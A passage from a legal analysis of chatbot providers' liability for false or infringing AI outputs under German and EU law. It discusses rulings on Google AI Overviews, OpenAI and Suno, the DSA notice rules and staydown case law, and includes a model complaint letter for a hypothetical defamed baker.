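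A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark itself, in its own commercial communication. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, this requires active conduct and control over the use, since an order to stop makes sense only against someone who can stop. The Berlin court held that the defendant had neither presented the texts as its own nor adopted them. Users would understand that AI was summarising search results in a new format, and would not expect the search engine to create content. The defendant did not steer the answers or choose the sources. The content depended solely on which published information matched the user's question, according to patterns the AI had recognised.

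The two courts' results are easier to reconcile than their reasons. Whether a company has used a sign for its own business, the question in trademark law, is a narrower question than whether it has caused a false statement. The Berlin texts also summarised pages that compared the perfumes, while the Munich overview contained an accusation that was not on any page. A court could consistently hold that Google does not use a perfume brand when it summarises an imitator's website, but does make a false statement when it invents an accusation of a scam.

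But the courts disagree about what users think and who is in control. Neither court cites a survey or any other evidence about users, so the reader has only the judges' impressions. On control, the Berlin court goes too far when it says that the answer depends solely on other people's information. It describes elsewhere how the system follows instructions for summarising web pages, which presumably come from the company that runs it. The Munich overview also shows that an answer can depart from everything in its sources. It is more accurate to say that the company controls how the system works but does not choose the individual sentence.

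The Berlin ruling is of limited use as an argument against a duty to act after notice. The claimant had sent a warning letter but expressly told the court that it was not alleging a wrongful failure to act after learning of an infringement. LG Berlin II therefore did not decide whether the defendant would have had to act on a complaint.

### Songs, and the user who provokes an answer

In a copyright case between GEMA, a German collecting society, and OpenAI, another chamber of the Munich court had already considered who controls an output. It issued its ruling, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), on 11 November 2025. GEMA's lawyers had switched off web search and asked ChatGPT questions such as what the lyrics of a particular song were. They received slightly altered lyrics of nine songs from the training data.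 The court held OpenAI directly liable for these outputs and ordered it to stop. It also held OpenAI liable for damages because the company had been at least negligent.

The court refused OpenAI's request for the same allowances that courts had made for search engines and platforms. It explained that duties of care in copyright law extend liability to people who contribute only indirectly to an infringement, so a direct infringer cannot use them to avoid liability. It did not consider OpenAI comparable to a host, because OpenAI was responsible for what its models contained and simple questions were enough to make the models output it. The court made this order even though it recorded that researchers had found no complete way to prevent such outputs. The judgment lists an appeal to the higher regional court in Munich (6 U 3662/25 e).

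LG München I (2026) applied this reasoning to Suno, a music generation service, on 31 July 2026 (case 42 O 763/25). A collecting society sued Suno's American operator over six pieces, including "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". The society's testers had entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no melody. For one song, they repeated the same request 176 times and selected the most striking result. The court accepted this method because repeating an unchanged request does not alter the probabilities of the system's possible answers. It held that, with 2.2 million visitors in a single month, the service would be communicating a song to the public even if only one request in 176 produced a recognisable version.

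That matters for a victim like Weiss, because the accusation may appear in only a small share of answers. A provider that pointed to this rarity in its defence would be making much the same argument as Suno's operator.

In both music cases the court accepted that a user who provokes an output might take over control of it, and thus responsibility for it. In the Suno case it contrasted open-ended requests with leading ones that steer the result. "What is Anna Weiss known for?" is clearly open-ended, while "Write that Anna Weiss is a convicted fraudster" is clearly leading. The search for Verlagshaus24 and "scam" falls in between, but Google could hardly blame users for steering the answer with a word that its own autocomplete had suggested.

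The music judgments also treat knowledge very differently from the hosting exemption. As an alternative argument, the court found that Suno's operator had acted with full knowledge of the consequences, and that it did not need to have known of the individual songs. The court relied partly on the fact that specialists had known since a 2021 study that models can memorise training data. It also pointed to the operator's control through its algorithm, the well-known practice of entering famous lyrics to make cover versions, and the operator's deliberate circumvention of YouTube's protection against downloading. If courts treated general knowledge of a model's weaknesses as enough for false statements, a complaint would add little, because every provider knows that its model sometimes invents things. Courts should be cautious about doing so, because Suno's operator chose the recordings and trained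 its model on them, whereas nobody at Weiss's provider selected a document that accuses her.

### Feng's case for liability after notice

Feng argues that the AI system, not the provider, actively generates an infringing output. In her view, a provider can therefore be at fault only for failing to take precautions against a danger that it controls and profits from, and its duty to do so should normally depend on notice. She objects that the Kiel ruling disregards knowledge and so risks requiring providers to monitor every output, which may be technically impracticable and economically disproportionate.

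Her first premise is hard to accept as it stands. A company that builds or buys a text generator, connects it to a public website and lets it answer questions is acting, even if nobody there chooses the words. However, the company could not have foreseen the particular sentence. That is a good reason not to award damages for the first false answer about Weiss, but it matters less for an injunction against future ones.

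Direct liability also does not by itself require a provider to monitor everything. The Munich injunction prohibits particular statements about two companies, and Google can comply without reading every overview about everybody else. Feng's concern about cost is more convincing when applied to how disputes begin. Under the autocomplete ruling, Google avoided an injunction over the word "Betrug" by removing it promptly. A direct interferer cannot avoid an injunction this way, and may have to sign a penalty-backed undertaking over a falsehood that it would gladly have corrected. This could become expensive for a service that answers a great many questions about people, although Google offered the Munich court no evidence that it would.

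Precedent also gives her some support. The 2013 autocomplete ruling, which she cites, required notice even for Google's own content. As she describes its reasoning, the Kiel court moved too quickly from attributing the content to the operator to holding the operator liable without notice. The Munich court's attempt to distinguish the autocomplete ruling is not entirely satisfactory.

Feng would also require providers to do more than wait for a complaint. Her duty of care includes precautions against infringing outputs, and she would treat a provider as knowing about an output if it failed to find out what it should have. But she limits this duty to find out to cases where the illegality is clearly apparent from the facts and circumstances. If the same limit applied to complaints, the Munich court's objection would apply, because a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of something plausible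 would have nobody to sue. The Munich court has the better argument here. A provider that can examine its own output and has received a reasoned complaint about it should not be able to refuse to act merely because the illegality is not obvious at first glance.

The Kiel court and Feng disagree outright about the period before any complaint, and the Munich court hedged on it. An appeal from Hamm would let the BGH decide whether a chatbot's false answers count as the business's own conduct. It might well do so without addressing notice, because a medical practice knows its own doctors' qualifications before anyone complains.

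## What a notice must contain and when it creates knowledge

Anna Weiss's letter will matter whether or not a court makes the provider's liability depend on notice. It may start a duty to check, and it will be her best evidence if she later claims damages. Article 16 of the DSA sets out the most detailed European rules on what such a letter should contain. These rules bind hosts, so they do not apply directly to generated answers, but they are the obvious starting point for a rule about chatbots.

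### The elements of a notice

The text of the DSA published by the Council of the European Union requires a host to enable people to submit notices with four elements. A notice should explain why the sender considers the content illegal and give the content's exact electronic location, with "additional information" where necessary. It should also include the sender's name and email address, except in reports of certain sexual offences against children, and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. The host must then decide on the notice in a timely, diligent and objective way, and tell the sender the result and how to contest it.

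Article 16 does not oblige the host to remove anything, but a host that ignores a good notice can lose the hosting exemption. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) says the legislators deliberately left out a duty to remove content because they feared that hosts would delete lawful content whenever they were in doubt.

Weiss may be able to meet the location requirement without a URL. Husovec explains that a URL is the primary way to identify content but not the only one. If the content is dynamic and has no URL, a screenshot with instructions for finding it may be enough. If the complaint is about behaviour, such as repeated spamming, the notice should identify who is responsible and give examples. Weiss's complaint is closest to this last kind, because she objects to something the chatbot does repeatedly and her screenshot is an example of it.

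How much the sender of a notice must explain depends on the content being reported. Child abuse material needs little explanation. Someone who complains about a defamatory statement of fact must say why it is incorrect, and the host should allow them to upload evidence.

### What the provider must be able to see

Under Article 16(3), a notice gives a host actual knowledge of a specific item if a diligent host could identify the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination". The European Commission had originally proposed that any notice with all the required elements should create knowledge. The final text follows *YouTube and Cyando*, a 2021 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on a video platform and a file-hosting service. The court required a notice to contain enough information for the operator to satisfy itself, without such an examination, that the content is illegal and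 that removing it is compatible with freedom of expression. A host can therefore receive a complete notice without gaining actual knowledge, and according to Husovec, it can gain that knowledge from a notice that omits the sender's name.

Weiss's complaint is legally simple, because a company may not invent a fraud conviction. The difficulty is factual, because the provider does not know whether she has been convicted. Under Recital 53 of the DSA, the illegality must be clear from the notice, and Husovec notes that this is often a problem in defamation cases. If a restaurant and its reviewer contradict each other, the host cannot tell who is right and does not have to act quickly.

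But when a restaurant complains about a review, the host has to consider that the reviewer may have eaten there. If a chatbot has made up Weiss's conviction, nobody is vouching for it. The provider can look for a source, and if it finds none, it has nothing to weigh against her reasoned denial. It should need much less evidence to accept her complaint than a host would need to delete a customer's review.

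### General awareness and notice of a class

A provider may know that its chatbot sometimes invents criminal convictions before anyone complains. For hosts, two rulings of the Court of Justice distinguish such general awareness from knowledge. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011, BAILII), which concerned eBay offers that infringed L'Oréal's trademarks, the court held that a marketplace cannot rely on the hosting exemption against a damages claim if it knew of facts from which "a diligent economic operator should have realised" that the offers were unlawful, and failed to act quickly. The operator need not have drawn that conclusion itself, but the test concerns particular offers. According to Feng, the court made it explicit in *YouTube and Cyando* that knowledge must concern specific content. This limit fits the ban on general monitoring, because a host that knows only that some of its videos are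 illegal would have to inspect all of them to find out which.

Notice of an output class is more specific than general awareness but broader than notice of a single item. "Your chatbot invents convictions" gives the provider only general awareness, because it does not help the provider tell which accusations are false. "Your chatbot says that Anna Weiss the baker has a fraud conviction, and she has none" covers answers that the chatbot has not yet given. All of them would be false for the same reason, so the provider would not have to investigate again when the accusation reappears in other words. "Stop your chatbot from saying bad things about me" fails as notice of a class, because some of the bad things might be true and the provider would have to examine each one.

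This suggests a workable test, under which a notice is specific enough for a whole class of outputs if its explanation is enough to determine whether every output in the class is unlawful. The test extends the case law and goes further than Article 16. Knowledge under Article 16(3) is limited to the specific item, and Husovec reads the location requirement as referring to existing content, which excludes notices that aim to prevent its return. A rule for generative models would have to depart from Article 16 on this point, because otherwise Weiss's letter would give the provider knowledge of only one answer, which her customer has already read.

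### Three weeks in Munich

The dispute over Google's AI Overviews shows how a complaint about a generated answer can proceed. LG München I records that the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, demanding that it stop displaying the overview and sign an undertaking backed by a penalty. They also sent the letter by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, where they resubmitted the complaint. On 10 February, a search still produced an overview that was similar in important respects. On 24 February, 22 days after the first letter, Google asked for more information.

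Google later argued in court that neither the letter nor the form had shown it an obvious violation. It said that it could not know whether the publishers had links to the dubious businesses, and that the complaints had not explained at all why the other accusations were false. It also objected that they did not show why the publishers were affected, since the overview mentioned one only through its shop and the other only in brackets. The court found that both publishers were recognisable.

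For the duty to check, the court found it enough that the complaints pointed out that the overview might be unlawful, and it did not analyze their wording. This threshold is much lower than the one in Article 16(3) and serves a different purpose. A notice that makes a violation plausible can reasonably oblige a provider to investigate. Whether the provider then knows that the statement is false depends on the evidence in the notice and on what a diligent check would find.

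Google's objection still had some merit. The court expected it to compare the overview with the linked pages, but that comparison could not show whether the publishers answered their telephone. A provider that needs evidence on such a point can fairly ask for it, but not three weeks later. In court, the publishers proved with a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other businesses, and Google offered no substantial reply. If a complainant attaches such a statement to the first letter, the provider will have fewer questions to ask.

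A well-designed form would also help by asking for the right details at the start. Husovec argues that a host with a simple and accessible form does not have to accept complaints that are hard to process, while a host without one may have to sort through them. In 2019 a German authority fined Facebook €2 million under an earlier national law, partly because its reporting form was too hard to find. Access is especially important for chatbots, because the person a chatbot defames may never have used it. If only account holders can report an answer, Weiss would have to open an account before she could complain.

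### Answers that the provider cannot reproduce

An employee of Weiss's provider who types in the customer's question will probably get a harmless answer. If the accusation appears in 2 per cent of answers, the employee would need about 149 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95). If the accusation arises only when web search is on, the employee will never see it with web search off, however many attempts they make.

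The notice should describe the conditions under which the model made the accusation, as far as the sender knows them. The most useful details are the exact question, or at least its topic, and anything the user typed earlier in the conversation. The notice should also include whether web search was on, and the date and product version, because the provider may have changed the model since. Knowing how many attempts were made and how many produced the accusation helps the provider decide how many tests to run.

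None of this should be a condition for a valid notice. Google argued in Munich that the publishers' application was too vague because it did not specify the search terms. LG München I disagreed, since the overviews showed which statements the publishers wanted to stop. Google also disputed that the overviews had ever appeared, but the court accepted emails with the overviews attached and a printed page of search results as sufficient evidence. The same approach would work for Weiss's notice. If her screenshot is credible and the accusation is false, the provider has reason to act even if it finds nothing in its own tests. If the provider suspects a forgery, it can check whether it still has the conversation, which Weiss cannot do.

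The privacy of most answers is also an argument against requiring providers to act on notices at all. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that a takedown system suits copyright because the infringement is public, whereas a chatbot answers one user at a time. In Zhang's view, a critical user may not be misled, and false information causes no substantial social harm unless the user spreads it. Zhang also expects a flood of vague and subjective complaints, and fears that researchers would spend too much time curating data and retraining models in response. Zhang would still leave companies free to offer reporting systems, which the paper says the market already encourages.

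The first argument does not work for defamation. Weiss can lose a wedding order because one customer believed a private answer, and many orders if the chatbot privately gives many people the same answer. The worry about vagueness is reasonable for complaints that an answer is biased or unethical, but a conviction either exists or does not. The cost depends on what the provider has to do, and some options may be cheaper than retraining. Market pressure is a weak substitute because it comes mainly from the chatbot's users, and Weiss may not be one of them.

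### Knowledge that does not come from the victim

A provider may learn of the accusation before Weiss does, through its own tests, a user's report or a newspaper. Feng accepts that knowledge need not come from the victim, but insists that a human must know that a specific output is illegal, and that what the model "knows" does not count.

If the provider tests its chatbot on a thousand private individuals and finds invented convictions in thirty cases, the overall rate gives it only general awareness. That may be a reason to improve the product, but it is not notice about Weiss. If an employee has read the answer about her and established that it is false, the provider already knows what it would learn from her letter, and it should not be able to wait for the letter. The case is harder when the accusation is in a log that nobody has read, or that somebody has read without knowing whether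 the accusation is true. The provider then has the output but no reason to think it unlawful.

If every such log counted as knowledge, a company could protect itself by testing less. Article 7 of the DSA addresses this problem for intermediary services. As Feng describes it, a service does not lose its exemption solely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and diligently. Because of the word "solely", a host that finds a specific illegal item and leaves it online cannot rely on having found it voluntarily. Feng wants the same principle for providers of generative systems. It would have to be a rule of national liability law, because Article 7 only preserves an exemption that probably does not cover these providers' outputs.

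A click on a "thumbs down" button shows the provider that a user disliked an answer, but not why. If Weiss's customer writes that the accusation is false and attaches proof, the provider should treat the report as notice, even though it came through a feedback button and not from Weiss. Article 16 allows anyone to notify a host, although in a defamation case someone other than the victim will often lack the evidence.

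A press report can contain everything a good notice would. Zhang cites an April 2023 Washington Post report that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal and named a real law professor as the accused. An employee of the provider who reads such an article learns what the output was, whom it concerned and why it was false. But a provider cannot be expected to read every local newspaper, and a claimant may find it hard to prove that anyone responsible saw a particular article unless someone sent it to the provider.

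Article 22 of the DSA requires online platforms to give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers" and decide on them without undue delay. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, explains that trusted flaggers used to be individuals or organisations that had voluntary arrangements with platforms. National regulators now certify organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms, and submit notices diligently, accurately and objectively. Their notices can still be wrong, and a flagger that submits a significant number of poor ones can lose its status. Feng would require publicly accessible generative services to accept notices from such organisations too. This would work best for material that an expert can recognise as illegal without the victim's help. A flagger cannot tell from a chatbot's answer whether Weiss has a conviction, but it could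 help her test the chatbot and document the results.

### Mistaken and dishonest notices

Suppose now that Anna Weiss really was convicted of defrauding her suppliers. She could send much the same letter to try to hide the conviction from her customers. A forum that believed her would delete one post, but a chatbot provider that did so might suppress every true answer about the conviction, for every user, without anyone noticing.

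False and careless notices were a known weakness of the older system for hosts. Husovec writes that before the DSA, hosts had to treat careful and reckless notices alike, so senders had more reason to send more notices than to send better ones. Hosts also often avoided the legal question by deleting content under their own terms. Husovec cites 2020 research in which platforms attributed about 96 per cent of their deletions to breaches of those terms and about 4 per cent to legal compliance. A chatbot provider could do the same by adopting a policy against discussing private individuals' criminal records. It would then never have to establish whether Weiss was telling the truth, and would suppress accurate answers along with false ones.

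The DSA now requires all but small services to publish figures every year, including the number of notices, the median time taken to act, and the possible error rate of automated tools. Platforms must also report how often they reversed a decision after a complaint and how often they stopped processing notices from people who abused the system. These figures can reveal problems but do not measure how many notices were wrong, because a mistake shows up as a reversal only if somebody complains. They cover content that users provide, so they probably leave out answers that a chatbot provider suppresses after a notice.

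The DSA's other safeguards rely on the user whose content is taken down to challenge the decision. The host must give that user reasons, and a platform must also let them complain free of charge and have qualified staff supervise how it decides the complaint. The user can then go to an independent dispute body, which should normally decide within 90 days but cannot bind either side. When a provider suppresses generated answers, no user is in a position to object, because the next person who asks about Weiss does not know what the chatbot would otherwise have said.

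A rule for generative models therefore needs to let other people object. The chatbot could tell users that it is withholding information because of a complaint, without repeating the accusation, and give them a way to contest this. If the chatbot no longer summarises a newspaper's accurate court report, the newspaper should also be able to submit a counter-statement. A person should review the evidence before the provider suppresses a whole class of answers, not only after someone objects. The DSA allows the initial decision to be automated, but this is easier to defend when a mistake removes a single post.

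Penalties for abuse would help less. Under Article 23, a platform must warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded notices and then suspend the processing of their notices for a time, but someone who wants to hide one conviction needs only one notice. The good-faith statement may be a better deterrent, because a provider could use it in a claim against a sender who lied.

### A notice for Anna Weiss

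Weiss's letter could read as follows, with the provider's details filled in:

> 3 November 2026
>
> Your chatbot has told one of my customers that I have a conviction for fraud. I have no convictions. Please stop the chatbot from repeating this claim.
>
> I own the Weiss bakery at Marktstraße 12 in Kassel. The answer mentions the bakery, so it refers to me and not to someone else with my name.
>
> On 12 October 2026, at about 7 p.m., my customer asked: "What is Anna Weiss, the baker in Kassel, known for?" She used your Android app with web search off. The app showed the model name [name]. The answer said that a court had convicted me in 2021 of cheating my suppliers. I attach a screenshot of the whole conversation. My customer agrees that you may look at your stored copy.
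>
> On 14 October I asked the same question 50 times, each time in a new conversation. Two answers said that I had a fraud conviction, in different words. I attach both.
>
> I also attach a certificate of conduct, which lists no convictions, and a signed declaration that I have none. I know of no publication that says otherwise. If you have found one, please send it to me.
>
> My complaint covers any statement that I have a conviction for fraud, in any wording or language. It does not cover other information about my bakery, or accurate information about other people called Anna Weiss.
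>
> Please confirm that you have received this letter, and tell me what you decide and why. If you refuse, please have a member of staff review the decision. I believe in good faith that this letter is accurate and complete.
>
> Anna Weiss, [email address]

Few people would write such a thorough letter without help, and the provider should not reject a simpler one. The provider needs to know what the chatbot said, which Anna Weiss the claim is about and why it is false. The model name and the fifty tests mainly save the provider time, and it can run such tests far more easily than she can.

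The certificate is harder to judge. It makes a dishonest notice harder but not impossible, because a German certificate of conduct can omit a minor sentence if it is the person's first, so the letter also includes a declaration. But a certificate takes time to obtain, and Weiss would have to give a document about her criminal record to the company that has just accused her of a crime. The provider should accept her signed declaration if it has looked for a source and found none, but it can fairly ask for more if it has found a court report that appears to be about her.

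## How far the duty reaches beyond the reported output

Anna Weiss's screenshot shows one sentence, but in her letter she asks the provider to stop any statement that she has a fraud conviction, in any wording or language. Whether the provider must stop all such statements is a version of the staydown question, which European courts have answered mainly for posts, videos and advertisements that users upload.

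### An insulted politician and "equivalent" content

In 2016 a Facebook user shared a news article with a photograph of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the Green group in the Austrian parliament, and called her a "corrupt oaf", among other things. Facebook refused her request to delete the comment. According to RPC's *Obligations to remove content*, a Vienna court issued an interim injunction in December 2016 that prohibited Facebook from spreading her photograph with the same or "equivalent" text. The appeal court upheld the injunction but required Facebook to act on equivalent text only after someone had reported it. For reworded insults, this was little more than takedown, since someone had to find and report each one.

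The case reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which had to decide whether the ban on general monitoring allows broader orders. It ruled on 3 October 2019, in case C-18/18, that a national court may order a host to remove identical content, whoever posts it. The order may also cover equivalent content, and SCL's *Orders to remove or block social media content can have worldwide reach* lists the conditions. The message must be essentially unchanged, and the content must contain the elements specified in the injunction, such as the name of the person concerned. Any differences in wording must be small enough that the host can rely on automated search tools and does not have to assess the content independently.

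The court reasoned that people could easily evade an order limited to the exact words, forcing the victim to sue repeatedly. Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) notes that the court considered the content illegal because of "the message conveyed" rather than a particular combination of words.

IRIS Legal Observations, a European newsletter on media law, reports that Facebook and digital rights activists criticised equivalent content as "a vague concept". Reed Smith reports the related objection that a person will have to interpret the message. These critics have a good point about insults, because people can reasonably disagree about whether "corrupt oaf" and "crooked clown" convey the same message, and a news report on the lawsuit may repeat the insult without endorsing it. Weiss's complaint is easier to handle, because most readers would agree on whether a sentence says that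 she has a fraud conviction.

Another objection is that such orders amount to general monitoring, because a host can find new copies only by scanning every new post. IRIS Legal Observations reports that defenders of the ruling reply that it does not oblige hosts to search all content actively. That is hard to accept, given how filters work. A better reply is that the ban on general monitoring concerns what a host must look for. A host that searches for one accusation against one named person need not judge anything else it scans. The condition about independent assessment protects this limit, because the host only compares new posts with something a court has already found unlawful.

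This also limits how far Weiss can rely on the ruling, because no court has examined the accusation against her and the provider has only her letter.

### Staydown in copyright legislation

The EU's Copyright Directive of 2019 introduced a staydown duty that does not need a court order. Article 17 applies to platforms that store large numbers of works uploaded by their users and make them available to the public, such as YouTube. A platform that has no licence for a work is liable when users upload it. To avoid liability, the platform must make its best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out works that rightholders have identified in advance. After a sufficiently substantiated notice, it must also remove the work quickly and make its best efforts to prevent future uploads of it.

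In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the parts of Article 17 that require prevention. The court agreed with Poland that platforms have to review uploads before publication and that, depending on the number and type of files, they need automatic filters to do so. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to such filters. The court found that this prior review restricts users' freedom of expression and that the EU legislature is responsible for the restriction. It nevertheless upheld Article 17, partly because a duty limited to licensing and takedown would protect rightholders less effectively.

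The court also relied on the directive's safeguards. Platforms need only make their best efforts to block infringements, but they must succeed in protecting lawful uploads. A filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The court added, drawing on the Glawischnig-Piesczek ruling, that platforms need not block content if they would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful.

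The court's requirement is more plausibly read as telling platforms to confine automatic blocking to clear cases and correct the remaining errors quickly than as forbidding filters from ever blocking anything lawful. No platform could comply with such a ban, since all filters make mistakes. The court probably did not intend one, because it also discussed complaints about wrongly blocked uploads and noted that a person must review them.

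Article 17 does not govern chatbot answers, because users do not upload them, but its history shows what staydown requires in practice. A copyright filter can compare an upload with a file from the rightholder, whereas Weiss can supply only a claim that the chatbot must not make. Feng points out that a filter that detects outputs mirroring the training data would miss false statements of fact. On the other hand, copyright law allows quotation, parody and criticism, which a filter may struggle to recognise. There are fewer lawful reasons to repeat the claim that Weiss has a fraud conviction, mainly to deny it or to report that somebody has said it.

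### One notice, many copies

Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German doctor and television presenter, took Meta to court over deepfakes on Facebook in which he appeared to advertise weight-loss products. The higher regional court in Frankfurt ruled in urgent proceedings on 4 March 2025 (case 16 W 10/25). According to MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video*, the court held that a host notified of one infringing post must also block posts with equivalent content, without waiting for another notice. heise online's *Doctor wins in court* likewise reports that Meta's duty extends beyond the individual posts.

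The von Hirschhausen decision goes further than the Glawischnig-Piesczek ruling because a notice was enough to start the duty, but it is more modest in the content it covers. According to SKW Schwarz, the law firm that represented von Hirschhausen, the court's category of "semantically identical" posts includes those with identical text and images. It also includes posts that differ mainly in presentation, such as resolution, cropping or colour filters, or that have an added caption that leaves the message unchanged. A new video with a different script might therefore require another notice. Weiss can cite the decision to argue that her letter is enough to start a duty to prevent repetition, but it gives her less support for extending that duty to every possible rewording.

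The hosting exemption does not prevent such orders. LG München I cited the Frankfurt decision on this point when it ruled on Google's AI Overviews. OLG München (2026) took the same view in January, in a dispute over an online profile. The order there could give the profile's web address, but a chatbot's future answers have no web address for an order to give.

A notice is only an allegation, so if a host wrongly accepts one under the Frankfurt approach, staydown repeats the mistake for every copy. Without staydown, however, von Hirschhausen would have had to watch Facebook indefinitely and report the same video each time someone cropped it differently. It seems better for the host to examine the first notice carefully than to make him send the same notice many times.

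### Duties that begin before publication

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian online marketplace. It falsely stated that a woman was offering sexual services, and included her photographs and telephone number. She complained, and Russmedia, which owns the site, removed the advertisement within an hour. By then other websites had copied it. A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court found for Russmedia because it regarded the company as a mere host.

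The Court of Justice held that Russmedia had duties before the woman complained, even though its response to her notice was about as good as a victim could hope for. According to the court's press release of 2 December 2025, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (CJEU, 2025), Russmedia was a "controller" under the GDPR, meaning that it helped decide why and how to process her personal data. Before publication, a marketplace like this must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as data about someone's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If not, it must refuse to publish unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take measures to stop other websites from unlawfully copying these advertisements. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, explains that the operator can be a joint controller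 with the user who posted the advertisement, and that the hosting exemption cannot limit its GDPR obligations.

*Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press* (2025), the CJEU's full judgment in Danish, explains why the duty starts so early. The operator of such a marketplace must design its service to identify advertisements containing sensitive data because it knows, or should know, that users may place them. Such general awareness would not count as knowledge of a specific item under the hosting exemption. The court also stressed that Russmedia published the advertisements for its own commercial purposes, reserved the right to alter them and pass them on to partners, and let people advertise anonymously.

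Verfassungsblog's *A General Obligation to Monitor* (2025) objects that the ruling abandons notice and takedown, which it considers the decisive difference between the internet and newspapers or television. Keller's *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (2026) warns that platforms will have an incentive to remove far more lawful expression. The court answered the first objection, as Woods (2025) discusses, by saying that GDPR duties cannot be classified as general monitoring. That settles the legal category, but a marketplace still cannot find the sensitive advertisements without examining the others too. A more persuasive answer is that the marketplace only has to look for certain kinds of data and check identity or consent, not investigate whether every advertisement is lawful.

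According to a critique on Verfassungsblog (2025), the damage will depend on whether courts read the ruling broadly or narrowly. The narrow reading has some support in the judgment, which ties the necessary measures to the context and risks of each service, and anonymous advertisements containing sensitive data are especially risky.

Weiss could argue that her case against the provider is stronger than the woman's case against Russmedia, because no user wrote the accusation. But a fraud conviction is not sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR, the provision at issue in Russmedia. Article 10 separately restricts the use of data about criminal convictions, but the court did not rule on that article. Her better argument is the GDPR's accuracy principle, which applies to all personal data. Controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, and must be able to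 show that what they publish is accurate. A provider that has no source for Weiss's conviction cannot show that. This suggests the provider has some duty before her letter arrives, although "reasonable" leaves its extent open.

### Four output classes for one accusation

The provider's duty towards Weiss could cover any of four classes of output, each containing the one before it. Class C, defined earlier, is the second.

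| Output class | What the provider must recognise | Fresh judgement of truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The sentence in the screenshot | An exact sequence of words | No |
| 2. The claim that this Anna Weiss has a fraud conviction, in any wording or language | The meaning of an answer and the person it concerns | No, unless new evidence appears |
| 3. Any false criminal accusation against her | Every accusation of a crime against her | Yes, for each new accusation |
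| 4. False criminal accusations against anyone | Every accusation of a crime against a real person | Yes, for each person and each accusation |

The Glawischnig-Piesczek and Frankfurt rulings both clearly support a duty to block identical content. For a chatbot, this would achieve very little because the wording of its answers varies. The filter could also block accurate answers because it ignores context. If a newspaper reports on Weiss's complaint and a user asks what the chatbot had wrongly said about her, an accurate answer might contain the blocked sentence.

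A duty that covers **the same claim in any wording or language** requires the provider to recognise what an answer means, but the provider has to decide only once whether the claim is true. Such a duty fits the conditions in the Glawischnig-Piesczek ruling well, since the person is named and the message stays the same, but that ruling concerned a court order. The Frankfurt decision supports letting a notice start the duty, but it concerned near-copies. Neither ruling goes quite far enough alone, but together they make a good case for extending the duty to reworded and translated claims.

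The main doubt is whether interpreting a sentence counts as an independent assessment. The Court of Justice wanted hosts to be able to use automated tools, which in 2019 mostly matched files and phrases. Language models can now compare the meaning of differently worded sentences, even across languages. A provider can therefore recognise more variants without having staff judge each one, and it seems reasonable for the duty to grow with that ability. Feng is more cautious and would limit output filters to manifest infringements that are substantially similar to what the victim reported, with human inspection where necessary. Most versions of the fraud claim would meet that standard.

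Some outputs about Anna Weiss would not repeat the reported wording. "Anna Weiss served a sentence for cheating her suppliers" makes the same claim without the word "conviction". "Prosecutors once investigated Anna Weiss for fraud" makes a different claim, which her certificate of conduct does not disprove. An answer might only hint at wrongdoing by advising the user to speak to her suppliers before ordering a cake.

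The Munich judgment on AI Overviews gives some guidance on such hints. The publishers asked the court to prohibit the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. LG München I refused because neither overview said this, and readers could at most have drawn that conclusion themselves. A court can prohibit an unstated claim only if it is factual and readers are bound to infer it. Under this test, the duty would cover the statement about serving a sentence but not the advice about suppliers.

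The Munich injunction also shows that a court can prohibit claims rather than exact wording. For example, it prohibits the claim that the publishers lure customers into subscription traps, and explains what that means. But it ties each prohibited claim to the way it appeared in the overviews. German courts generally extend an injunction to statements with the same core content, though the parties can still argue about where that core ends. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

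Weiss's provider must also be ready to reconsider. If a court convicted her of fraud two years later, a permanent block would suppress a true statement. The provider should therefore record why it accepted the notice and reopen its decision if somebody submits credible evidence.

**Any false criminal accusation against her.** A model that has invented a fraud conviction might also invent a theft, so Weiss would understandably like protection against both. But the provider cannot tell from her denial of one crime whether she has committed another. Her certificate of conduct is evidence against almost any claim that she has a criminal conviction, so her notice could reasonably cover all such claims if she says so. The certificate would not, however, disprove a statement that the police once suspected her of arson.

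The rulings on hosts count against a duty to block every false accusation about the affected person. An accusation of theft does not convey essentially the same message as one of fraud, and the provider would have to assess independently whether each new accusation is true. LG München I likewise prohibited only specific claims that Google had already made.

A duty of care could still require something less demanding. Once the provider knows that its model has generated a false criminal accusation against Weiss, it can test the model for other accusations against him and look for a source for each. If it finds none, it can withhold the accusation without deciding whether it is true. This resembles the comparison with source pages that the Munich court expected of Google. Withholding unsourced accusations would occasionally suppress a true one, but that seems acceptable when it affects only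 one person who has already been falsely accused.

Weiss's letter gives the provider no way to judge accusations against other people. A host whose duty covered false criminal accusations against anyone would have to look for unlawful content about everyone, which the ban on general monitoring is meant to prevent. The Glawischnig-Piesczek and Poland rulings therefore count strongly against a duty this broad.

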